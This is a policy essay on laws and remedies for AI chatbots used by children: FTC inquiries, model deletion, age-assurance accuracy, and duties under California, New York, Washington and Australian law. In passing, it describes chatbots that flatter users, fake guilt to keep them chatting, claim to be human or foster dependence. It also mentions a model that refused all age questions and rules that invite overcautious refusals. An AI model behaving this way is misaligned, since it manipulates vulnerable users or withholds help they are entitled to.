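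These orders came under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency gather information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. No findings appear to be public yet, and such studies can be slow. The FTC began one on social media and streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, its findings on companions would appear in mid-2029, by which time the companies will have replaced every model the FTC asked about.

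The FTC has meanwhile widened its attention to frontier models. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) covers an inquiry that emerged in September, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports legally binding demands in October. Public concern about the most capable models had grown for reasons other than the companion study, so the study should not be credited with these steps. The steps suggest that the FTC considers its powers broad enough to ask about model safety.

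Section 5 is probably the more useful US power here. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A chatbot that pressures children not to log off might meet this test, even if it stores nothing they type. But the FTC would have to prove the injury, and companies would get little warning of which practices were unlawful. An order binds only the company that signed it, so another chatbot company could still argue that the same practice was lawful.

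### Deleting a model

Model deletion is the most severe remedy privacy regulators have used against AI. The company must destroy both the unlawfully obtained data and the model or algorithm it built from that data, so that it can't keep the benefit of breaking the law.

The FTC first required companies to destroy algorithms in a COPPA case in March 2022, against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. According to the government's complaint, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13, and hundreds who later changed their profiles to show they were under 13 kept their access. The companies paid $1.5 million. They also had to delete the data they had collected from children without proper consent, and destroy any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from it.

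The threat of deletion is credible against a company like Kurbo. Its app had one purpose, the unlawful data was central to it, and few people outside the company would suffer if the algorithm disappeared. The threat is less credible against the provider of a frontier model, because a judge would hesitate to order deletion and the provider's lawyers would know that. Suppose training costs $2 billion, and unlawfully collected children's conversations supply one word in every 10,000 of the training data. Their proportional share of the cost is $200,000. Deleting the model would destroy the whole $2 billion investment and harm the hospitals and software companies that had built products on it.

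The provider could instead try to remove the influence of the offending data, a process known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that this has worked. Addae and colleagues warn that models can memorise details from their training data and later reveal them. Even if 1,000 attempts to extract a child's address fail, the model may still contain it.

A more realistic order would delete only part of the provider's work. Companies usually train a base model on a huge body of text, then spend much less time and money tuning it for conversation. If the children's data entered only at the tuning stage, a court could order the company to destroy the tuned versions and start again from a clean copy of the base model. That might take weeks and cost millions of dollars, which is painful but proportionate enough for a judge to order. Such an order works only if the company has kept the clean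 copy and a reliable record of which data went into each version. A rule requiring such records would make deletion a more credible threat, even if regulators rarely sought it.

Deletion orders can also come too late. TikTok's case took two years to get from lawsuit to proposed settlement. By then a provider would probably have retired the model in question, so it would lose almost nothing by deleting it. Its successor might have learned from the old model's answers, and it isn't settled whether an order like Kurbo's would cover the successor. If the provider had published the model for anyone to download, copies would survive on other people's computers whatever the court ordered.

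Courts may find it easier to make a company give up its profits than its model. In the Meta case, the judge held that COPPA allows courts to order a company to hand over its gains. But the states would still have had to estimate how much Meta earned from under-13s' data, which is difficult when that data is a tiny part of a model that does thousands of things.

Neither remedy is designed to change what a model says. If a companion app keeps children talking by flattering them, its developer could delete the model, hand over the profits, and train a replacement on conversations from consenting adults. If the developer still rewarded the replacement for keeping people in the chat, it would probably learn to flatter children too.

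## Should a duty protect only children, or every user?

A chatbot that flatters a lonely child to keep her talking will probably flatter a lonely adult too, but most of the duties described so far protect only children. To apply such a duty, a company has to know which of its users are children, and every method of finding out is sometimes wrong or requires people to give up some privacy. A duty towards every user avoids this problem but can take away things that adults reasonably want.

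### The choice in the law

Like the UK's Children's Code, two California laws that take effect in January 2027 let companies choose between checking ages and protecting everyone, according to the law firm Orrick's tracker of state laws. The state's rewritten design code requires a business to estimate its users' ages with a level of certainty "appropriate to the risks" or extend children's privacy protections to all of them. Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots, requires operators to check ages or apply its protections to everyone.

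None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for how certain a service must be of a user's age. The EU's guidelines on protecting minors come closest to a test. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that the criteria are a method's accuracy, its reliability in real conditions, its resistance to evasion, how far it intrudes on users' rights and whether it disadvantages particular groups. These criteria often conflict. For example, a passport check is much more accurate than a box marked "I am over 18", but it is also much more intrusive.

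### How companies establish age

Self-declaration is the cheapest method and the easiest to cheat. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 use a service with a minimum age of 13. The charity Internet Matters (2026) told a government consultation that 58% of UK children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot. When the charity tested popular chatbots, most relied on the age a user typed in, and some did not require an account.

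Identity documents are much harder to fake, but they show who the user is as well as how old they are. A company can limit what it learns by having a third party check the documents and pass on only the result.

NIST, the US standards agency, tests software that estimates a person's age from a picture of their face. In the May 2026 results, the best algorithm wrongly estimated that 1.7% of young people were 25 or older, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If a service for over-18s sets its threshold at 25, few children get through, but many 20-year-olds fail and have to prove their age some other way.

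From January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires the company behind a phone's or computer's operating system, rather than the app, to ask for the main user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account. The company then gives apps the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) but not the date of birth. An app's developer must request the bracket when a user downloads and opens the app, and must treat it as the main evidence of age unless the developer has clear and convincing information that it is wrong. For devices and apps already in use, the deadline is July 2027.

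The act also addresses a weakness in COPPA, which gave companies an incentive not to learn their users' ages. A developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age, even if it deliberately ignores it. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for negligence and $7,500 for intentional violations.

However, nobody verifies the age entered into the device. A parent can enter a false one, and a family tablet registered to a parent will send an adult signal no matter who is using it. The act doesn't make developers liable for shared devices. It is also unclear what a chatbot company must do when a user whose device is marked "adult" types that she is 11. The message might count as clear and convincing information about the user's age, but the user might also be joking or role-playing, or a younger sister might have typed it.

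### How children get around checks

Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in a study published in 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult. One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and the software estimated his age as 15.

The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* defends age checks on behalf of the industry that sells them. About a third of the children (32%) said they had bypassed a check. The most common method was giving a false date of birth (13%), and the association argues that better technology would replace checks that rely on this. 9% had used someone else's login, 8% someone else's device and 7% a VPN, which hides a user's location. The association adds that the moustache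 story came from focus groups, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work.

The industry is right that a child entering a false birthday is not evidence of how well face scans work. The survey's findings on parents are a bigger problem for the industry, because 26% had let their child bypass a check and 17% had actively helped. A better algorithm won't stop a parent from scanning their own face in place of the child's. These parents could also enter a false age under California's device system. Some of them, though, may have judged that their child was ready for the service.

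Even so, most of the platforms in Wood's second study had some form of age check. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concludes that highly effective checks work when companies implement them properly, but that no single method eliminates evasion. Ofcom wants app stores and device makers to add further protection.

### Guessing age from behaviour

Several AI companies now also estimate age from how people use a service. OpenAI began rolling out such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and their stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. If the estimate is uncertain, the system is supposed to apply the safer experience.

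Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed ChatGPT users in a teen mode if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they say they are between 13 and 17 (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026)). The mode limits graphic violence and romantic role-play, among other things. An adult placed there by mistake keeps the account and can restore the full version with a selfie or an identity document. Persona, a contractor, checks these, deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI only the result and age information.

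OpenAI acknowledges that the system is "not perfect" but does not give an error rate on either page. The only figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which, according to The Decoder, reported that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. That figure may be out of date, as OpenAI has said it is still improving the system. No comparable figure seems to be public for adults mistaken for teenagers, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults who resented having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake.

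An outside test in October suggests that the system can miss obvious clues to a user's age. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used accounts registered to adults over many days, and none switched to teen mode, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may not behave much like real teenagers' accounts, so the result doesn't show how often the system misses teenagers in general. But if an account can stay in adult mode after the chatbot acknowledges the user's stated age, better prediction alone won't fix the problem.

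*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an experimental system for identifying under-18s from conversation alone. The test used 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues, half of them attributed to minors, in which nobody stated an age. Many of the adults were students or had worries typical of teenagers, which made the task harder. The system caught 90% of the minors, and 94% of the users it flagged were minors, which works out at about 6% of adults wrongly flagged. On a smaller, harder set, 50 human readers were right 73% of the time. Real users may be easier or harder to classify than invented ones.

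Voice is an obvious clue to age, because young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three general AI models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models were wrong between 2.5% and 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the recording. These were not the newest models, so current ones may do better.

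Some of the failures had little to do with how good the model was. A software fault garbled the recordings sent to one model, which confidently described young children as middle-aged. In another case, the provider replaced a model with one that refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13 or 18. Neither fault triggered a warning. With the replacement model, an app's error rate would have been 0% if it treated a refusal as "child" and 100% if it treated a refusal as "adult".

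Retries also undermine a check that looks accurate. In one experiment the error rate was 6.1% per answer, but the researchers questioned the model 27 times about each child, and 68% of the children passed at least once. A company that reports a low error rate should also report how many attempts it allows.

### What the error rates mean

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, 10% of them children. Its classifier catches 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 children and 45,000 adults, and it misses 10,000 children. A third of the users it flags are therefore adults, even though it is right about 95% of adults. The proportion depends heavily on who uses the service:

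| Share of users who are children | Children flagged | Children missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as on a tool for office work | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 30%, as on a homework app | 270,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 11% |

The middle row is probably closest to ChatGPT. OpenAI counts more than a billion weekly users, about 100 million of them under 18 according to The Decoder. A 12% miss rate would leave about 12 million of those minors in the adult version. Every 1% of adults wrongly flagged as minors would be about nine million people.

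A company can identify more children by flagging users on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more adults. If the classifier in the example flagged 97% of children and 15% of adults, it would flag 7,000 more children and 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra child. That might be acceptable if a flag only turned off romantic role-play, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag locked people out until they produced a passport.

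The tenth of children who are missed are also unlikely to be a random sample. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version will lie about her age and may learn to avoid mentioning school, and she could be one of the children the duty was most meant to protect.

Behavioural prediction has two further drawbacks. Ofcom doesn't accept it as highly effective where a service must keep children out, because it works only after a child has signed up and used the service for some time. It also requires the company to analyse every user's behaviour, including that of adults who never asked for anything age-restricted. The Children's Code treats this as profiling, which must be off by default for children, though a company could argue that it qualifies for the exception for profiling that serves the child.

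### The case against age checks for chatbots

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, sets out the objections in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. It argues that legislators are reusing an approach designed for social media that doesn't suit chatbots. The more accurate age checks require adults to reveal who they are, and some adults have no government ID. The line between restricted and unrestricted conversation is hard to draw, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a conversation about sexual orientation counts as sexual. Bans and broad restrictions would also cut young people off from support at times when nobody else may be available, such as three in the morning.

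ITIF concludes that parents should be able to set an optional "child flag" on a device, which services with age-restricted content would have to respect. This would put no burden on other adults. But it would protect only children whose parents knew about the flag and turned it on, and optional parental controls have a poor record. Under California's version, anyone setting up an account is asked for an age, so it will probably reach many more children.

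*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), by researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. More than 20 US states require age checks on websites where a large share of the content, typically a third, is pornographic, and the Supreme Court let Texas's law take effect in 2025. A chatbot writes each reply on request, so it has no stock of content to measure, and an age check might have to cover the whole service. Adults could then have to pass one even to ask for a recipe.

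The NYU researchers also worry about privacy and about chilling effects, where people avoid lawful speech because they fear the consequences. A man who would ask an anonymous chatbot about his drinking might not ask one that had just scanned his driving licence. The concern is plausible, but neither critique estimates how many people would stay silent.

Their best evidence is that some users avoid the checks. After US states introduced age checks for pornography, some users turned to VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Sites without checks also gained British visitors in the month after the UK's rules took effect. Chatbot users could similarly move to an offshore companion app or run a model without safeguards on a home computer. Many of the people who switched pornography sites were presumably adults, and VPN use among UK children has stayed at around 8% since the rules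 began, so this evidence doesn't show that large numbers of children would switch chatbots. But it does suggest that the strictest checks should apply to as few features as possible.

### Protection by default

Many advocates for children dislike bans and identity checks too, but they don't want to leave protection to parents. Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues argue in *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) that children already use services built for adults, and that the harm comes mainly from how companies design those services. Excluding children leaves the design unchanged and takes away friendships and support that some of them depend on. A company should therefore treat children as legitimate users and make its service safe for them from the start, unless the service is really meant for adults. If everyone gets the safe version, nobody has to identify themselves, and a child can't get around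 the protections by lying about her age.

Adults may want to turn a default protection off, but if that takes one tap, a child can do it too. Protection by default therefore avoids the need for identification only for users who leave it on. Internet Matters opposes a blanket social media ban for under-16s and wants safer defaults, but it also supports effective age checks for the riskiest features.

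Even so, this arrangement reduces the number of checks. Suppose one adult in five on the million-user chatbot wants a restricted feature. The company would check those 180,000 adults but not the other 720,000. If one child in five also tried, and the check wrongly passed 2% of them on a single attempt, 400 children would get through, compared with the 10,000 that the classifier missed. Children who borrow an adult's account would add many more, but borrowing an account gets around almost any method.

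Whether the default is fair to adults depends on what it restricts. Few adults would miss a persona that begs them to stay, but many would miss frank medical information and would have good reason to object if they needed a face scan to get it back.

### Adults in crisis

Suicide is the clearest case for protecting every user. A 19-year-old who tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself is in as much danger as a 17-year-old who does. If the duty covered only minors, a company could lawfully give the older user a worse response, and it could fail to help a child it mistook for an adult. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots avoids both problems because it requires a crisis protocol for users of all ages.

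Knowing a user's age doesn't guarantee a good response either. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's new teen mode on accounts it had confirmed were in that mode, and the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. For this duty, a company would probably save more lives by improving the model's replies than by improving its age estimates.

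But adults shouldn't always get the same response as children. Adam's Law allows an operator to respond to an imminent threat by notifying a linked parent, which would be a serious breach of confidence if the user were 40. Topic restrictions designed for teenagers can also fail adults. A widow may want to talk about exactly how her husband died, and a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal. A model that gave them a helpline number and changed the subject would leave the widow's question unanswered and might endanger the nurse's patient. A better rule would require the same attention to signs of danger for everyone and leave the model free to discuss the subject when those signs are absent.

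### Adults who want frankness or a companion

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned a version of ChatGPT that could write erotica. The principle is reasonable, since adults may lawfully read erotica and take many risks that mainly affect themselves. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan and that the company postponed it indefinitely while it struggled with errors in its age detection and other safety problems. Protecting everyone from a feature like this would mean denying it to adults, so a company that wants to offer it needs a reliable age check.

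Other duties don't deprive adults of anything they would knowingly choose. An adult probably wouldn't ask for a chatbot that falsely claims to be human or invents a reason for him to feel guilty about logging off, even if he wanted a romantic companion, a blunt estimate of how long he has to live, or a chatbot that swears at him. These tricks work only if the user doesn't recognise them, so banning them for all ages would restrict companies much more than users. An exception for fiction would still let people write manipulative characters.

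Flattery is harder to classify because people like it. ITIF argues against restricting sycophantic language, citing research in which users preferred models that told them what they wanted to hear, even when the models gave bad advice. The finding supports letting adults choose a warm tone, but it doesn't show that they would choose to be misled about their medication, and a user who can't recognise bad advice hasn't really accepted the risk. ITIF's stronger argument is that a duty would be hard to draft because people disagree about where politeness becomes sycophancy. A duty limited to false or dangerous reassurance would be easier to define than one against flattery in general.

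Companionship is the hardest case for letting adults choose for themselves. Adults who knowingly start a relationship with a chatbot can't foresee how much they will depend on it two years later, and the lonelier they are, the harder it will be to leave. But treating every lonely adult as a child would be insulting, and might take away company they can't easily replace. A law could let them keep the companion while requiring the provider, whatever the user's age, to make leaving easy and not to exploit the user's attachment.

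The company that trains a frontier model often knows nothing about the people who use it through other firms' apps. It can still train the model to take suicidal users seriously and never to pose as a human, whoever is writing. Decisions about who may use romantic role-play are better left to the app's developer, who will receive California's age signal and could include the user's age bracket in the hidden instructions sent with each message. The model could then adjust its replies without the company that trained it learning the user's name or date of birth.

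## What do the new chatbot laws require a model to do?

US states have started to write rules for what a chatbot may say, and some are precise enough to apply to a single sentence. Legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026. According to Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225* (2026), Washington's HB 2225 became law on 24 March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, as do the first parts of California's Adam's Law (SB 1119), but the California law's rules on chatbot behaviour start that July.

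These laws put duties on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to users. The company that trained the model has no duties under them unless it is also the operator. An operator can meet some of the duties with a timer or a banner, but for others it needs a model that behaves well. Most of the rules require a protocol or "reasonable measures", so one bad reply doesn't necessarily break the law.

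### Which chatbots count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it. The bill excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can't talk about anything outside the game, and voice-activated speakers that don't form relationships or stir emotions.

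A programming tool would normally fall within the first exclusion, even if its underlying model could act as a companion. The word "only" makes this less certain, because an engineer might also use the tool to talk about his divorce.

A homework app that keeps its chatbot to school subjects probably can't meet a pupil's social needs, so it falls outside the definition. This is less clear if the app remembers each pupil and asks about their weekend. SB 243 has no exclusion for education, but Washington's law excludes narrow teaching tools that don't offer open-ended companionship.

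A general assistant with a memory appears to meet every part of California's definition. It will discuss almost anything, and people don't use it only for work. Its operator could object that the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, simulate relationships and fulfil social needs. But a court would probably give more weight to the words of the statute than to a committee's summary of a later bill.

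There is also a practical case for covering assistants. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that policy typically assumes people seek emotional support from AI deliberately, and they examine how routine use can lead people to it instead. For example, a pupil might ask an assistant for help with algebra and end up talking about her parents' separation, without ever having chosen a companion product.

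New York's definition is narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a chatbot counts as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant that never asks such questions is not covered, even if users regularly confide in it. Washington's definition is wider than California's because it leaves out the test of social needs. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* warns that the definition could cover many ordinary business chatbots as they become more conversational.

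New York's legislature has since voted for a bill with a much broader definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) would restrict what any generative AI system with "ongoing, adaptive responses" may say to minors, with exceptions for limited uses such as customer service. It went to Governor Kathy Hochul in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

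### Saying that it is an AI

The simplest duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires one in every case, at the start of an interaction and then every three hours, although the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) requires a notice for adults at the start and every three hours, and for minors every hour.

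These intervals are easy to program but can produce odd results. A 14-year-old who has four separate 50-minute chats in a day would see four notices in Washington but might see only one in New York. Neither law specifies how long a pause must last to end a continuous conversation.

Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or saying anything else that conflicts with the notice. Suppose a user asks a character whether it is real, and it replies that it is sitting in a flat in Seattle. A banner above the chat would still satisfy New York's notice rule, but Washington's rule applies to the reply itself. For children, Adam's Law also covers claims that the chatbot is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

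The notices may not achieve much. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2025) argued that disclosure alone may do little, and quoted a user who knew his companion was software but was sure the relationship was real. Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, told Washington legislators that chatbots' most powerful manipulative technique is calling themselves "I". He also said in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that a notice every three hours would not be enough to counter it. The final law requires hourly notices for minors but lets chatbots use the first person. Banning it would be easy to enforce, but it would make almost every chatbot awkward to use, and there is little evidence that it would make anyone less attached.

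### Responding to talk of suicide

All four laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the three older ones protect adults as well as children. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. SB 243 also requires a referral and makes operators publish their protocol. Washington's law adds eating disorders to the signs a chatbot must look for, and also covers replies that describe how to commit self-harm.

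The duty clearly applies if a user types that she has bought pills and doesn't want to wake up. It is less clear whether it applies if she asks how many tablets are dangerous, or says that everyone would be better off without her. The laws leave the operator to set the threshold for detection, and none of them specifies a minimum detection rate.

The reporting rules don't fill this gap. Washington requires operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, and from July 2027 California operators must report the same figure to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Two companies could each report 10,000 justified referrals even if one had 11,000 users in crisis and the other had 40,000. The first would have referred about 91% of those users and the second 25%. California's SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which might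 help if the state insists on seeing the results.

### Refusing sexual content with minors

SB 243 probably covers less than most parents would expect. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This requirement doesn't cover a chatbot that writes an explicit story for a 15-year-old, because the story is neither an image nor a direct instruction to the minor.

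Washington's rule covers "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue", which would include the story. It applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors. The law doesn't define suggestive dialogue, so it could encourage the same overcautious refusals as Australia's broad duty.

Adam's Law uses the term "obscene matter", which has a fairly narrow legal meaning, so some sexual writing may fall outside it. The law also covers "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", which is probably the more useful rule for companion apps. That rule applies to a chatbot that plays a 14-year-old's boyfriend even if nothing sexual happens. The UK government intends to use age limits to keep children away from sexual chatbots and sexual features.

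### Prompting breaks

SB 243 requires operators to give known minors a reminder every three hours to take a break, but a child can ignore it. From July 2027, Adam's Law replaces the reminder with a default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, through a linked account. Notifications and long-term memory are also off by default, with some allowance for users aged 16 and 17 to resume stored conversations.

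Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), allows a chatbot to keep information it needs for a child's safety even when its memory is off. This largely solves the problem of a chatbot forgetting that a child mentioned self-harm earlier. The time limits have no similar exception. If a child starts to talk about suicide after 58 minutes, the operator needs a way to hand her over to human help without breaking the limit or cutting her off. The limits also make the definition of a companion chatbot more important. If the definition covers a general assistant, two hours of revision would use up a pupil's allowance for the day.

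California will probably protect minors less in the first half of 2027 than it does now. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1119*, an analysis of an earlier draft, industry group TechNet complained that the new law overlapped with SB 243. The final act removes the overlap by deleting SB 243's special duties to minors, which Orrick lists as ending on 1 January, but the section that replaces them doesn't start until 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, companies won't have to give minors break reminders or restrict sexual content for them during those six months. The suicide protocol stays in force. Companies may well keep their existing safeguards, since removing them for six months would save little and look bad.

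The UK plans mandatory breaks too. According to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government intends to put its first set of new online safety regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and bring changes into force in spring 2027.

### Alerting a parent

Only Adam's Law includes a duty to alert parents. When an operator determines that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" to herself, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. An operator that always provides the connection therefore doesn't have to warn a parent at that stage. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed herself based on her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable, and it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

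The choice makes sense because a parent is sometimes the danger. If a girl says that her father hits her and she wants to die, alerting him could make things worse. The law permits the alert only if it doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and the operator must tell her that it is being sent.

False alarms are another reason for restraint. Suppose a chatbot has one million child users, of whom 50 are in imminent danger on a given day. A detector that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others would produce about 500 false alarms, more than nine in ten of all its alerts. An unnecessary link to a helpline does little damage, but an unnecessary message to a parent could teach a child never to tell the chatbot, or perhaps anyone, about her feelings again.

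### Not fostering dependence

Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that SB 243 has no rule against the techniques chatbots can use to keep people attached. The New York law now in force doesn't have one either. Washington's law, Adam's Law and Australia's new act each address these techniques, but with very different wording.

Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The most precise of the law's eight examples is simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. A regulator could check for this with the repeated goodbye test described earlier. Testing for "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" is much harder because,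 as with nudges, the company may not have designed the behaviour. The company could then argue that the praise had no purpose, though a regulator could partly answer this by pointing out that the definition focuses on what the techniques cause.

Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. They include flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", claims to understand a child through a special relationship, and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". The flattery wording avoids the question of design, but someone must still judge what is proportionate. On reliance, Washington's equivalent refers to *exclusive* reliance, so a chatbot that offers itself as one source of comfort among several is probably acceptable there but may not be in California.

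Australia describes the result it wants to avoid. In October its lower house amended the Digital Duty of Care bill to list as a harm chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it" as a substitute for human relationships. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which takes this wording from the Guardian, notes that the behaviour must both simulate intimacy and foster dependence. The change doesn't stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The Senate amended the bill before it became law in November, so the final wording may differ. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* confirms that the law gives AI chatbot providers specific duties to protect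 under-18s from harmful material.

This approach can cover manipulation that nobody thought to list, including the kind that builds up over weeks. But it gives engineers little guidance. Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, complained that the whole act rests on "undefined concepts of harm" (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). For dependence, the criticism seems fair. A company can't tell from the October wording whether a child who chats for an hour each night is dependent, or how to find out whether she would otherwise have spent that hour with friends.

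The UK has yet to address dependence directly. In the House of Lords in March, Baroness Kidron objected that the proposed power over chatbots didn't define a chatbot and covered only illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Parallel Parliament also records another speaker saying in April that this restriction left out lawful designs that mimic human relationships and make children emotionally dependent.

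### One lonely teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot late one evening that it is the only one who understands her. The operator knows her age, and she hasn't mentioned self-harm. The table compares four possible replies. The laws require reasonable measures rather than perfect replies, so "against the rule" means the operator must try to prevent that kind of reply. The Australian column uses the October wording.

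| Reply | Washington | Adam's Law | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand you better than anyone at school. Come back tomorrow and tell me everything." | Against the rule: prompts her to return for companionship | Against the rule: claims a special understanding | Probably against the rule: puts itself above her classmates |
| "You can lean on me tonight. Is there a friend you could lean on too?" | Probably allowed: the reliance isn't exclusive | Probably against the rule: encourages emotional reliance | Probably allowed: points her towards a friend |
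| "That sounds lonely. I'm an AI, so I can't know you the way a friend could. Who used to get you, even a little? We could work out what to say to them." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I am a computer program. Please speak to a trusted adult." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

SB 243 and New York's current law would permit all four replies, as long as the required notices appeared. If her next message said that she no longer saw the point of being alive, all the US laws would require a crisis referral.

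The third reply is warm and helps her reconnect with someone. The fourth is safe for the company but could leave her feeling that even the chatbot had rejected her. None of the laws gives the operator a reason to prefer the third, and the fourth is easier to produce reliably. A broad rule can also make the third reply legally risky. If it began "I'm glad you told me", a strict reader could say it claimed an emotion, contrary to Adam's Law. The New York bill would go further by restricting any output that suggests the chatbot experiences human emotions or that is framed as its personal opinion. A chatbot that told a 12-year-old it liked her poem could break both rules.

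Even the third reply might foster dependence if she heard a similar one every night for three months. To detect this, the operator would have to look at her pattern of use as well as individual replies, which would mean monitoring a child's private conversations more closely.

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of Adam's Law too prescriptive, and ITIF prefers optional controls and lessons in AI literacy. It is fair to criticise the length of the list, but a shorter, vaguer law would not be easier to comply with. The rules on dependence that are most likely to work describe behaviour a tester can recognise in a transcript, such as trying to make a child feel guilty for saying goodbye.

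### What companies had already promised

Some AI companies wrote similar rules for their models before these laws existed. In May 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for training its Claude models, including one to choose the response least intended to build a relationship with the user. The constitution that replaced the list in January 2026 is less strict. It allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Under the constitution, Claude must also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and must give basic safety information or point to emergency services when a life is at risk. Companies that build products on Claude are not supposed to be able to turn off these last two protections.

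Anthropic applies these rules to users of all ages. Its own chatbot was restricted to adults when the company published the constitution, but the constitution notes that Claude may still interact with children, including through other companies' products.

In December 2025, about two months after California's governor signed SB 243, OpenAI added separate principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, direct the model to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, and rule out immersive romantic role-play. SB 243 itself contains no rule on offline relationships or romance.

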